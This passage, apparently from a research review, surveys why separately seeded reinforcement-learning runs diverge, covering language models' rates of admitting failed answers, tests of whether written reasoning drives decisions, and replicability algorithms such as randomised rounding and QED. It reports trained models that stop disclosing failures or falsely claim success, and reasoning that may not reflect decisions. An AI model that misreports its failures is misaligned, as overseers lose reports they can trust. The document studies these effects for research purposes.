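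Another experiment tested whether a run's disclosure rate is already settled halfway through training. At two points in each of two runs, the researchers saved the complete state of the run, including the network weights, the optimiser's memory and the order of the remaining puzzles. They restored each saved state ten times and continued training to step 300, changing only the random sampling of tokens.

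| Run and branching point | Disclosure rate at step 300 | Problems solved at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| First run, step 150 | 56–91% | 62–73% |
| First run, step 240 | 61–87% | 57–71% |
| Second run, step 150 | 11–88% | 46–72% |
| Second run, step 240 | 18–53% | 62–70% |

The third row has the widest spread of eight such tests, whose median standard deviation was 10 points. The four tests not shown in the table measured how often the model used an arbitrary sentence. Accuracy in the third row also ranged over 26 points, so those ten models did not have similar returns. Even so, each row shows that models with an identical history can diverge late in training.

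### Why some habits drift and others hold

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a meaningless habit to find out whether the drift was specific to admitting failure. They fine-tuned a model to begin a random half of its responses with "Thanks for the question." The reward did not depend on the phrase. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 runs.

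In a follow-up experiment, each prompt ended with "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and the model learned to use the same phrase only after A. The reward did not depend on this rule either, but 19 of 20 runs still followed it perfectly at step 300, and the other followed it 99.3% of the time.

The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. Suppose four of eight responses to a prompt begin with the phrase, and the only two correct responses happen to be among those four. The average advantage of responses with the phrase is (2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25)/4 = 0.25, so the update makes the phrase more likely even though it didn't help. In another run, the correct responses could happen to be among those without the phrase, and the update would make it less likely. If all eight responses begin with the phrase, their advantages add up to zero, so the update neither favours nor discourages it. A habit that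 the model shows about half the time can therefore become more or less common by chance, while a habit it always or never shows in a given situation can change little in this way.

The researchers also trained models to end failed attempts with one of two irrelevant sentences. "A copper kettle rests on the kitchen shelf" appeared in 59% to 94% of failures across 20 runs, but "Roses are red, violets are blue" appeared in 10% to 91%. The two sentences had the same role in training, so something about the wording must also have affected how much their frequency varied between runs.

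#### Unfair blame for honest reports

GRPO also penalizes admitting failure. An admission almost always appears in a response that earned no reward, so whenever some responses in a group succeed, the update makes the admission less likely along with the mistake. This bias appeared in all 517 groups checked.

The evidence doesn't support the idea that this bias causes the differences between runs. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admission from blame raised disclosure by 19 points on average. In three larger experiments with 15, 20 and 20 pairs, the average changes were +5, +5 and −1 points, none of them distinguishable from zero. Shielding also didn't reliably make the runs more alike.

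#### A paragraph break

The layout of a response also affected disclosure. In the fine-tuning examples, an admission always began a new paragraph. When the researchers stopped trained models just after their last failed attempt and inserted a paragraph break, the average admission rate rose from 71% to 83%, and the standard deviation across runs fell from 16 points to 7. Telling the models that the answer was wrong made little further difference.

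Some models that hadn't admitted failure could therefore do so when the text prompted them to. The models almost never produced the break at that point by themselves, though, so the test shows what they could do after an unusual prompt but not whether a silent model had recognised its mistake.

### Reference anchoring and its cost

Feng and colleagues then tried to make runs agree by bringing back a penalty for leaving the reference model. Their version, *failure-conditional reference anchoring*, applies only to responses that are wrong but correctly formatted. For each token in such a response, the penalty is proportional to:

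e^r − r − 1, where r = ln(π_ref / π)

Here π_ref and π are the probabilities that the reference model and the current model give the token. The penalty is zero if they are equal. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the current model gives it 0.1, then r = 0.69 and the penalty is 0.31 before multiplying by β, which was 0.04. The formula's average over tokens sampled from the current model equals the KL divergence from the current model to the reference model. Correct responses carry no penalty, so it does not restrict what the model learns from them.

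The researchers compared anchored runs with otherwise identical unanchored ones. The third column shows the standard deviation of disclosure with anchoring as a percentage of the standard deviation without it.

| Model and task | Pairs of runs | Remaining spread in disclosure | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 47% | −6.0 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 30% | −8.3 points |
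| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 32% | +6.9 points |

Anchoring made disclosure more consistent in all three settings, but it reduced accuracy in both experiments with the smaller model. Part of the benefit in the first row came from slower learning. The unanchored model reached the anchored model's accuracy at about step 150, when its standard deviation was 13.9 points. At that same accuracy, the anchored model's standard deviation was 8.9 points, about a third lower.

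Anchoring barely changed the average disclosure rate in the first row, but with the 7B model it raised the rate from 32% to 80%, apparently because unanchored training had removed much of the model's original habit of disclosure. Anchoring also reduced the 7B model's false claims of success from 27% of failures to 14%.

Anchoring only the words around the admission would reduce accuracy less, but at the strength the researchers tested, it had no detectable effect on the spread. Anchoring only the failed reasoning before the admission roughly halved the spread, but reduced accuracy about as much as anchoring the whole response. The model needed to change that reasoning to get better at the puzzle.

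The timing of the penalty may also matter. The researchers continued training from ten saved states of anchored runs, with the penalty either on or off. The spread among continuations was 6.5 points with the penalty on and 13.8 points with it off, and accuracy was about 4 points lower with it on. When they introduced the penalty halfway through runs that had trained without it, the spread fell by 40%, but this result was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

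Anchoring preserves what the starting model already does, so it would preserve dishonest habits too. Directly rewarding honest reports avoids this, but it requires a reliable way to recognise them and works only while the model still produces some. In an experiment with programming tasks, the reward alone couldn't restore accurate failure reports once the model had stopped writing them.

### Does the reasoning affect the action?

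*Why2Speak*, the source of the three-run comparison in the first section, measured a different safety-related trait: whether a model's decision depends on its written reasoning. Its models read a group conversation, reason in writing, and decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. If the decision doesn't depend on the reasoning, a person who reads the reasoning learns little about why the model acted.

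The starting model changed 27.7% of its decisions when the researchers cut off the second half of the reasoning, and 40.3% when they replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length. The *dependence gap* is the second rate minus the first, here 12.6 percentage points. A positive gap means that keeping half of the real reasoning helped preserve the original decision.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO three times under each of two rewards. One reward depended only on whether the decision was correct. The other, a "faithfulness" reward, added a bonus when cutting the reasoning short would have changed a correct decision. Every run started from the same model, so the seeds could affect only the adapter's initial weights, the prompts and the sampling.

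| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Correct decisions plus faithfulness bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

In the second run with the accuracy reward, half of the real reasoning preserved the decision less well than filler did. Each gap was statistically significant when the researchers treated each conversation as a data point. But if each run is a data point, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap under the accuracy reward is about −0.20 to +0.26, assuming the gaps are roughly normally distributed across runs.

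The three gaps under the faithfulness reward are all positive and closer together, with an equivalent interval of about 0.03 to 0.14. This might mean the bonus made training more consistent. But all three gaps are below the starting model's 0.126, so there is no evidence that the bonus increased dependence.

The runs may have varied because so little of the data affected training. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all eight responses received the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. With 16 prompts per step, a typical update depended on the responses to roughly one conversation. The study doesn't report accuracy for each of the six runs, so they can't be matched by return, and differences in skill could also have contributed to the variation.

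### Failure types in programming

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, found much smaller differences between runs. They trained models to solve competitive programming problems, where a program must give the right output and run fast enough on large inputs. One reward used all the tests, and another used only those with inputs shorter than 1,000 characters, which slow programs can often pass.

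The researchers trained three models with different seeds under each reward. Models of the same size started from the same fine-tuned network, and all were trained without a KL penalty. The table gives the average and standard deviation over three runs of the 32-billion-parameter model after 6,000 training steps.

| Result | Short tests only | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 61.7% ± 0.5 | 61.6% ± 0.2 |
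| Hard problems: too slow or too much memory | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
| Hard problems: wrong answer or crash | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |

The two groups solved almost the same share of problems but failed in different ways because their rewards differed. Runs with the same reward were much more alike. The pattern also held for a model with 7 billion parameters.

The reward may explain the agreement. If the tests include large inputs, a slow program gets no reward, so training pushes every run towards faster programs. Countdown's reward didn't push runs towards any particular rate of honesty. The programming runs also show that a KL penalty isn't necessary for consistent behaviour when the reward depends on that behaviour.

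Seeds with similar totals could still fail on different problems. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues blended the weights of a model trained on short tests with those of one trained on all tests, in many proportions. The share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat over a wide range of blends, but 47% of the problems were solved by only some of the blends. Comparing the seeds problem by problem would show whether they also differ in which problems they fail.

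### Greek reasoning, with the pattern reversed

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) adapted large open models to reason in Greek and trained one version three times with different seeds, using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The seed set the adapter's initial weights and the order of the examples. Across the three runs, the score varied while some of the behaviour held steady.

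| Run | Score | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of letters in reasoning | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2 | 10% | 100% | 132 words |
| 2 | 68.7 | 41% | 100% | 148 words |
| 3 | 76.4 | 3% | 100% | 152 words |

The last two columns show medians. The second run scored up to 7.7 points below the others, a larger gap than any the researchers had found between training recipes. Language and length were stable across runs, but the second run left out the requested answer line far more often.

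The language was stable across runs partly because of a ceiling effect. Every reasoning example in Greek taught the same habit, so all three runs learned it almost completely, as they did the rule about markers A and B. Length is better evidence of similarity because it could have varied more, although the longest median was 15% above the shortest.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos later applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The share of answers without the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5%, while about 98% of the reasoning remained in Greek. Reinforcement learning can therefore correct one habit and leave another intact. This fits the idea that a habit the starting model shows nearly every time is likely to survive training, but a before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether separate reinforcement-learning runs would produce models that behave alike.

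### Settling on one style from pretraining

The starting model can also contain several competing styles. To know exactly what was in the pretraining data, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch in *Echo Chamber*. The data included solutions to mathematics problems in three recognisable formats: Python functions (from a dataset called TinyGSM), code between special tags, and ordinary prose.

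Reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers to school mathematics problems. A 150-million-parameter model switched almost entirely to answering with Python functions during its first pass through the problems, which was also when its accuracy improved most. A one-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same mixture settled on prose instead.

Models usually settled on the style in which they were most accurate before reinforcement learning, but not always. One small model began by writing 62% of its solutions as tagged code and 28% as Python functions, and ended up writing Python functions. When the researchers doubled the amount of tagged code in pretraining, the starting proportions were similar, but the model settled on tagged code even though its Python solutions had been more accurate at the start. Its final accuracy was also lower.

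A stronger KL penalty sometimes preserved a minority style. With PPO, raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.001 to 0.01 kept some prose solutions without reducing final accuracy. With GRPO, the model still converged on Python functions at the higher value. The two programs applied the penalty differently, one through the reward and the other through the training loss, so the same β may not have the same effect in both.

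These comparisons changed the data, model size or algorithm, so they don't show whether two seeds would lead the same starting model to different styles. If two styles are about equally accurate, a small early lead could decide which one the model adopts, as may have happened with AlphaZero's replies to the Ruy Lopez. In one GRPO run, the model first moved towards prose and then switched to Python functions during a temporary drop in accuracy, which suggests that the style can still change after training begins. Repeating that run with 20 seeds and counting the final styles would directly test whether the seed affects the style.

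### Reward, starting model and chance

These results conflict less than they appear to. The programming runs handled slow programs similarly because the reward penalised such programs. The Greek models used the same language because their examples showed clearly which one to use. In Countdown, the reward did not depend on whether the model admitted failure, and the starting model did so only some of the time, so chance had more influence.

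This explanation also fits the simulated driving runs in the section on partners. Those runs started from the same human-like policy and were penalized for departing from it. But a shared start isn't enough by itself to make runs behave alike, since every Countdown model in the same group of runs began with identical weights. Not every language model varies as much as Qwen and OLMo. In small tests with three runs each, Feng and colleagues found no comparable spread in disclosure for Gemma-2-2B or a version of Qwen trained on another model's reasoning. Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern, with high disclosure in every run but substantial variation in accuracy.

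Three runs are too few to establish that a behaviour is stable. If none of the three shows an unwanted behaviour, up to 63% of future runs could still show it, by the formula in the section on measurement. A standard deviation from three runs is also very imprecise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the true value behind their observed 4.4 points could be between 2.3 and 27.7. By the same method, the programming study's 1.3 points for slow programs could reflect a true standard deviation of about 8. That study provides stronger evidence for a difference between the two rewards than for close agreement between seeds.

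Three runs will usually reveal a large spread. If disclosure rates follow a bell curve with the 18.5-point standard deviation from the first Countdown experiment, three runs would all land within 10 points of one another only about 8% of the time. A small pilot is therefore worth running before a larger study, though finding a small spread in the pilot isn't enough reason to stop looking for differences between seeds.

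Developers could also measure how often the starting model shows each behaviour they care about before reinforcement learning. A behaviour that appears about half the time and that the reward ignores is an obvious candidate for repeated runs. Relying on this measurement alone is risky, because the habits of writing the kettle and roses sentences drifted by very different amounts even though they had the same role in training.

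## Algorithms designed to make separate runs agree

Anchoring language models to a reference model made separate runs more alike but sometimes reduced accuracy. Researchers have also designed algorithms for mazes, games and simulated robots specifically to make separate runs agree.

These algorithms are also experiments, because if a change to training raises agreement without lowering the return, the task did not require the earlier differences. Copying one trained agent already shows that agents can agree without losing return, so the harder question is whether runs that exchange no information can arrive at the same behaviour and still score well.

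### Replicability keeps the seed and changes the data

A replicable algorithm gives the same output when someone runs it again on fresh data with the same internal randomness. Impagliazzo and colleagues proposed this definition in 2022 for other kinds of machine learning, and two groups adapted it to reinforcement learning the following year. An algorithm A is ρ-replicable if:

Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

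S₁ and S₂ are independent sets of data from the same environment, and both runs share the random string r, which in practice is a seed. With ρ = 0.1, at least 90% of such pairs of runs must produce exactly the same policy.

The two runs share a seed for the program's own random choices, such as the initial weights, but chance events in the environment still differ between them. Agreement under these conditions is much more demanding than repeatability in the hovering-drone simulator, where the environment's random events were the same in every run.

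Replicability does not guarantee that runs with different seeds agree. Suppose a program has computed the exact values in the five-by-five maze and uses its seed to choose between right and up in the 16 tied squares. The program is perfectly replicable because runs with the same seed always produce the same policy, but two runs with different seeds disagree in about half of the tied squares. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* that a replicable algorithm may produce an exponentially large number of different policies, because each seed can lead to a different one.

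### Randomised rounding

Suppose two runs estimate the value of the same action as 0.51 and 0.53. If a grid has boundaries at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, rounding each estimate to the midpoint of its interval makes both 0.5. But a fixed grid fails when a boundary lies between the estimates. For example, 0.59 and 0.61 become 0.5 and 0.7, which are further apart than before.

The solution is to shift the grid by a random amount that both runs take from the shared seed. The two estimates then round differently only if a boundary lands between them. The estimates are 0.02 apart and the boundaries are 0.2 apart, so this happens with probability 0.02/0.2 = 10%. Rounding moves each estimate by at most 0.1, half the width of an interval. Wider intervals would make agreement more likely but the estimates less accurate.

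A whole policy depends on many estimates, such as the 32 action values outside the goal in the three-by-three maze. If each pair of estimates is 0.02 apart and each value has its own random shift, the probability that all 32 pairs round to the same values is 0.9³², or about 3%. Raising that probability to 90% would require the two runs' estimates to be about 30 times closer. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so this would take roughly 900 times as much data.

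If the two runs had different seeds, they would use different grids. An estimate of 0.52 rounds to 0.53 on a grid with boundaries at 0.43 and 0.63, but to 0.47 on one with boundaries at 0.37 and 0.57. The rounded values would differ even if the original estimates were identical, although the resulting policies might still agree.

### The cost of replicability in small tasks

The first results were for *tabular* tasks, which are small enough for the program to keep a separate estimate for every state and action. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2023) illustrated the problem in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* with a small grid that has two goals. Each move has a 30% chance of slipping to the left or right of the intended direction. A standard algorithm produced two different policies on this grid, one more likely to reach the left goal and the other the right.

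Their first replicable algorithm assumes a simulator that can supply a possible next state for any state and action. In each iteration, the program estimates the value of every action from a sample of next states, then rounds the estimates to a randomly shifted grid. If both runs round to the same values, they start the next iteration with identical values, so small differences don't cascade in the way that Nagarajan and colleagues described.

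Exploration adds a problem, because an agent's early data determines where it goes next. The second algorithm encourages exploration by treating unfamiliar actions as if they earned the maximum reward. Once the agent has tried an action in a state often enough, the algorithm marks that state-action pair as known and uses the data it has collected. With a fixed threshold of 103 visits, a run with 102 visits and a run with 104 would treat the pair differently, so the algorithm draws the threshold at random, using a seed that both runs share. If it draws from the range 100 to 200, the threshold falls between 102 and 104 only 2% of the time.

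The theoretical guarantees require very large samples. For the exploring algorithm, the main term in the bound grows like S⁷A⁷, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. Eaton and colleagues tested the simpler algorithm by running it 150 times on the two-goal grid with different samples and counting how many runs produced exactly the same value function. The runs quickly settled on a small set of slightly different value functions. Removing most of the remaining differences took somewhat more data, but still several orders of magnitude less than the theoretical bound.

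Later theory closed much of this gap. Hopkins, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Generative to Episodic*, reduced the number of samples needed with exploration to about S²A for tasks with short episodes. With 100 states and four actions, and leaving out the other factors, the number falls from about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ to 40,000. Their agent can explore differently in each run, and the program then uses rounding to extract the same set of important, easily reached states from both. It learns a policy for those states and ignores the rest, which matter little to the return.

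Hopkins and colleagues also proved that the number of samples any replicable algorithm needs grows at least as fast as S². For ordinary reinforcement learning it grows only as fast as S, so exact replicability necessarily requires more samples when there are many more states than actions. Their most sample-efficient algorithm has no known fast implementation, but a faster version needs about S³A samples.

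### Guarantees that hold across seeds

Two relaxed definitions come closer to the question of whether agents trained with different seeds act alike.

*Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (Karbasi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposed *approximate replicability*, which lets two runs use different data and different seeds and requires only that, with high probability, their action probabilities be close in every state. The paper's algorithm first estimates the action values accurately, then gives each action a probability that rises smoothly with its value instead of always choosing the best one. Small differences between two runs' estimates then cause only small differences in their action probabilities.

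Approximate replicability requires far fewer samples than exact replicability. If N is the number of state-action pairs, the efficient method for exact replicability needs a number of samples that grows like N³, while approximate replicability needs a number that grows like N, as in ordinary learning. For 400 pairs, these terms are 64 million and 400, before multiplying by factors for accuracy and the discount rate. Karbasi and colleagues also reduced the sample growth for exact replicability to N², but the running time of their method grows exponentially with N.

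The result assumes a simulator that can sample every state-action pair, so both runs end up with accurate values for all pairs. Agents that explore on their own and use a neural network to estimate the values of unsampled pairs are not guaranteed this accuracy.

*List replicability* allows runs to return different policies, but with high probability every run's policy must exactly match one on a list of at most k policies that depends only on the task. Zhang and colleagues gave an algorithm for which k grows like S²AH², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. They also proved that, when high accuracy is required, no algorithm can guarantee a list shorter than about SAH/3. With 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, their exact formula gives a minimum of 1,733 policies. That is a tiny share of the 4²⁰⁰⁰ possible policies, but runs can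 still return many different ones.

The algorithm puts the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one whose estimated value is within a set tolerance of the best. If right came before up in the order, every run would choose right over up in the maze's tied squares. With a tolerance of 0.02, however, one run might estimate a gap of 0.019 and accept an action that another run rejects because it estimates a gap of 0.021. The algorithm therefore draws the tolerance at random too, so that it rarely falls between two runs' estimates. Zhang and colleagues also added this rule to practical methods such as deep Q-learning and found that it made training more stable.

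The table compares these definitions with behavioural consistency, the measure that Hussing and colleagues use.

| Property | Seeds of the two runs | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Replicability | Same | The exact policy |
| List replicability | Different | Each policy comes from one short list |
| Approximate replicability | Different | Action probabilities in every state, approximately |
| Behavioural consistency | Different | Action probabilities, on average over the states that trained agents visit |

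### Linear models, CartPole and Atari

Large tasks have too many states to list their values in a table, so the program has to generalise from the states it has seen. The simplest way is to describe each state-action pair with a fixed set of numbers, called features, and estimate its value as a weighted sum of them. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, gave the first efficient replicable algorithms for tasks in which the rewards and transition probabilities are also linear in the features.

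Their method rounds the weights, which works only if two runs reach nearly the same weights before rounding. Several sets of weights may fit the data equally well, so the researchers added a penalty for large weights, a standard technique called *ridge regression*. The penalised problem has exactly one best solution, and two large samples from the same source give similar solutions.

With exploration, their proof covers runs that collect on the order of this many episodes:

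d⁵⁶ · H⁶² / (ε⁴⁴ · ρ²)

In this formula, ε is the permitted loss in return, and a logarithmic factor is left out. With two features, two steps per episode, and ε and ρ both equal to 0.1, the formula gives about 3 × 10⁸¹. "Efficient" in this field means only that the resources needed grow as a power of each quantity, not exponentially. The bound is an amount of data sufficient for the proof, which may be more than a real run needs.

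#### CartPole

The researchers tested a simpler version on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The program learned from recorded data in five rounds of ridge regression and rounded the weights to a grid of width 0.2. Each of 100 runs used a different sample of the recordings. The researchers measured the average return and the largest share of runs with identical weights.

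The runs became replicable with only a fraction of the available data, and high replicability tended to accompany high returns. The strength of the ridge penalty made little difference. Identical weights are much stronger evidence that runs behave alike than a high rate of action agreement, because they guarantee the same policy in every state, including emergencies.

However, the agents didn't collect their own data, which removes one of the main reasons runs diverge. The samples also came from one fixed collection. If each run used a random half of it, any two runs would share about half their training data, so they would probably agree more than runs on fresh data.

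#### Atari

The theory doesn't cover neural networks, but Eaton and colleagues also tried rounding with them. They trained agents on MsPacman and Breakout with PQN, a recent form of deep Q-learning, and rounded the network's value estimates to multiples of 0.4. They also tested *weight decay*, which keeps the network's weights small and serves a similar purpose to the ridge penalty. They compared ordinary training, each change alone, and both together, using 15 seeds for each. They measured agreement by giving every pair of agents the same recorded states from expert play and counting how often the two chose the same action.

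This experiment bears directly on the seed question, because the seeds differed and the grid was fixed. The results were:

- Weight decay alone was not enough to produce high agreement in either game.
- Rounding alone increased agreement, but in Breakout the return was low. The agents agreed on the wrong actions.
- Rounding with weight decay kept the higher agreement, and the return was within the normal variation of ordinary training.

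Eaton and colleagues attribute the effect of rounding partly to the small action gaps in these games. On a grid of 0.4, action values of 1.05 and 1.15 both round to 1.2. If the program breaks ties in a fixed order, every run will then choose the same action. This is harmless when the actions are nearly equal. But rounding could also explain the failure in Breakout, since a grid that is too coarse would hide differences that matter, and the program would choose by the fixed order instead.

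Results from the combined method suggest that at least some of the original disagreement was unnecessary. The evidence is limited to two games, and a return within the normal variation doesn't show that the returns are equivalent (see the section on measurement). The researchers also increased exploration in these experiments, because rounding reduces policy churn and agents with less churn try fewer new actions.

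### QED: matching the temperature to the disagreement

In May 2026, Hussing and colleagues introduced *Q-value Expectile Disagreement* (QED), which makes an agent's actions more random wherever another run would probably have learned different values. It does not try to make policies identical.

It builds on the *Boltzmann policy*, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ is the temperature. Suppose one run values two actions at 1.0 and 0.9, and another values them at 0.9 and 1.0. The table shows how the temperature affects the distance between their policies.

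| Temperature | Run 1: chance of first action | Run 2: chance of first action | KL divergence | Average value each run gives up, by its own estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 10 | Less than 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% | 1.5 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 38% | 0.12 | 0.038 |

A small difference between runs in their value estimates leads to opposite behaviour at the lowest temperature. The policies are similar at the highest temperature, but each run often takes an action with a lower value by its own estimates.

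#### The theorem

The theory section shows that the KL divergence between two runs' policies in a state is at most 2δ/τ, where δ is the largest difference between the runs' values for any action in that state and τ is the temperature. A designer can therefore choose a number κ and keep the divergence to at most 2κ by having both runs use the temperature δ/κ in that state, or a fixed minimum temperature if the minimum is higher. In the example, δ is 0.1, so choosing κ = 0.5 gives a temperature of 0.2 and guarantees a divergence of at most 1. The actual divergence is 0.12, well below that limit.

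The proof compares the two policies one action at a time:

ln(π₁/π₂) = (Q₁ − Q₂)/τ + ln(Z₂/Z₁)

Z₁ and Z₂ are the sums of exp(Q/τ) over all actions, which make each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The first term on the right is at most δ/τ, because the two Q-values for any action differ by at most δ. For the same reason, each exponential in Z₂ is at most e^(δ/τ) times the matching one in Z₁, so the second term is also at most δ/τ. The KL divergence is the average of the left-hand side over the actions the first policy takes, so it can't exceed 2δ/τ.

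In the example, Z₁ and Z₂ are equal at any temperature, so the second term is zero. At τ = 0.2, the first term is +0.5 for one action and −0.5 for the other. These mostly cancel in the average, which is why the true divergence is far below the bound.

A second theorem bounds the loss in return. Suppose two runs with finitely many actions share the temperature from this rule and update their values exactly. Each update multiplies the disagreement between them by at most γ, so the temperature falls towards its minimum. The values end up within γ · τ_min · ln(number of actions)/(1 − γ) of the best policy's values. With γ = 0.99, a minimum temperature of 0.001 and four actions, the error is at most about 0.14, on a scale where returns can reach 100. In theory, the agents can therefore start with very random behaviour and become less random as their values converge.

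#### Estimating disagreement within one run

In practice, a training run has no access to the values another run has learned, so QED estimates the difference between runs from the difference between two critics within one run. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method for training robot controllers, already has these critics, which are separate networks that estimate the same action values from shared data.

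In each state, the program samples eight actions from the current policy and measures the difference between the two critics' estimates for each. It summarises these differences with an *expectile*, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large values. At the level the researchers used, 0.9, amounts above the expectile count nine times as much as amounts below it. If seven differences are 0.1 and one is 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.15 and the expectile is about 0.33. The researchers avoided searching all actions for the largest difference because that would pick out actions the agent has hardly tried, where both critics are unreliable.

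The temperature is then:

τ = expectile / (k × number of action dimensions)

A smaller k gives higher temperatures and requires more agreement. For a robot with six motors and an expectile of 0.33, k = 0.4 gives a temperature of about 0.14. Halving k would double this to 0.27, but QED caps the temperature at 0.2. QED also prevents the temperature from falling below SAC's usual value, so that the agent keeps exploring early in training, when both critics may agree only because neither has learned anything.

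To test whether disagreement between the critics can substitute for differences between runs, the researchers compared the two in 18 tasks. The critics' disagreement early in training accounted for 77% of the variation in differences between runs (R² = 0.77). This supports using the critics to tell which tasks will produce large differences, but it is weaker support for using them to set a temperature for every state, as QED does. Some of the correlation could arise because tasks with larger value estimates would tend to show larger disagreements of both kinds. And because the two critics learn from the same data, they may agree about a route that another run never discovered.

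#### Why not simply raise the temperature?

A simple experiment by Hussing and colleagues shows the danger of too much randomness. The task has one state and actions from −5 to 5, and the reward peaks at −2 and 2. They gave the program only recorded actions between −3 and 0 and did not let it collect more, so it had no data about the peak at 2.

At a temperature of 0.1, the policy settled on the left-hand peak. At 0.15, it spread over the whole range, and training began to use the critics' estimates for actions with no data. These estimates grew without limit, predicting rewards that did not exist, and the policy drifted to the right in response until it had left both peaks.

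The researchers therefore applied QED only to algorithms with some protection against such errors. One was SAC with *layer normalisation*, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a moderate range. The other, MAD-SAC, also trains the critics on experience generated by a learned model of the environment, which gives them some information about untried actions.

### Results on 18 simulated control tasks

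Hussing and colleagues trained each version with ten seeds on 18 tasks, including balancing a pole, reaching for a target and running on two or four legs. Each run lasted two million steps. Without QED, both algorithms earned high returns, but the KL divergence between runs was very large. This is some of the broadest evidence that agents with high returns can have very different action probabilities.

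QED reduced the divergence by about two orders of magnitude, and the return did not fall when k was well chosen. But bringing the divergence close to 1, the level the researchers consider important for similar behaviour over many steps, required a small k, which lowered the return by about 5% for MAD-SAC and more than 10% for SAC.

Learning was also slower, because the agent keeps acting randomly until its critics agree. That can take a long time, and it isn't clear when they should agree. In tasks with more motors, the trade-off between return and similarity was steeper, and the divergence often stayed above 1.

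With MAD-SAC, stronger consistency also made returns more alike, reducing the uncertainty in the average return by up to half. This didn't happen with SAC, because some of its runs became unstable and failed. The effect was clearest on a task with a one-legged hopping robot, where returns usually vary widely between runs. QED improved the average return on this task, and with k = 0.2 all ten runs reached the same performance.

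The researchers compared groups of runs with similar typical returns rather than individually matched policies. Their main results average only the middle half of the scores, which could hide a few failed runs. Even so, if high scores depended on the original differences between runs, it would be hard to explain how divergence fell a hundredfold while typical returns stayed similar.

### Did the agents become more alike, or only more random?

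QED widens action distributions, which lowers the KL divergence between them even if their centres do not move. For the two robot controllers in the section on measurement, making the noise ten times wider reduced the divergence a hundredfold without bringing the average commands any closer together.

The measure could also exaggerate the original differences because of when the researchers computed the divergence. The controllers draw a number from a bell curve and then squash it into the motor's allowed range, from −1 to 1, but the researchers compared the curves before this squashing. Two curves centered on 5 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, have a divergence of 50, even though both give the motor practically the same command, almost exactly 1.

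Hussing and colleagues therefore also compared the MAD-SAC policies by the summed distance between their actions, the rollout measure described earlier. QED reduced this distance considerably, and smaller values of k reduced it further. Extra randomness alone would not bring the actions closer together, and would push them apart if the measurement included the noise, so the result is good evidence that the agents' typical actions became more alike. But the researchers give no error bars and average over all the tasks, so it is unclear whether every task followed the pattern.

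The behavior of the running cheetahs is consistent with this measurement. Three agents trained with QED all began with a wide jump, unlike the three ordinary agents described earlier. This is only one task, and the researchers chose it partly because the agents performed well on it and had fairly low divergence.

A second experiment replaced QED's changing temperature with various fixed ones. High fixed temperatures also reduced the divergence, which confirms that adding randomness easily lowers the KL score, but they caused more runs to fail. At the lowest divergence in the comparison, the average return was about 7% lower with a fixed temperature than with QED. The experiment doesn't show whether QED's runs behaved more alike or just had wider action distributions, so the action distances remain the main evidence against the objection that wider distributions explain the lower divergence.

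The agents may have converged on one behaviour because QED helps separate runs find the same solution to the original task, or because it changes which solutions work well. An agent whose actions are very noisy needs a gait that tolerates stumbling, and fewer gaits may do so. One way to check is to test the ordinary agents with the same amount of added noise. If only some of their gaits still worked, and those resembled the QED gait, the second explanation would look more likely.

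### When agreement is undesirable

When separate runs agree, a change in behaviour after an engineer adjusts the reward is more likely to come from the adjustment. Agreement doesn't help if the shared behaviour is bad. The Breakout agents agreed on poor actions, and the three language models that Feng and colleagues trained for longer came to agree because they all almost never admitted failure.

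Neither rounding nor QED lets the designer choose the shared behaviour. QED pulls every run towards a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, under which a dangerous action is as likely as a safe one. Reference anchoring does favour particular behaviour, but only that of the starting model.

Agents with similar action probabilities can also fail to coordinate. If two players each pull one of ten levers at random, their policies are identical and the KL divergence between them is zero, but they pull the same lever only one time in ten. A method that spreads probability evenly over equivalent choices won't by itself make partners choose the same one, as they need to.

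Differences between runs are sometimes useful. Five taxi policies reliably completed seven jobs by voting on each action, although only one of them could do so alone. Five identical policies would have gained nothing from voting. Researchers training robot arms to insert pegs also relied on differences between runs. If every run had learned to drop the peg and catch it again, they would have had no better method to select.

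Disagreement between runs can also help a designer find a gap in the reward. Rudin and colleagues' robots walked in different directions, which showed that the reward didn't specify one. If an algorithm had made every robot walk sideways, the designer might have assumed that the task required it. Hussing and colleagues leave open when to preserve such diversity and when to remove it. A designer could reasonably train several ordinary agents first, decide which of their differences matter, and put those choices into the reward before using a method that makes the runs agree.
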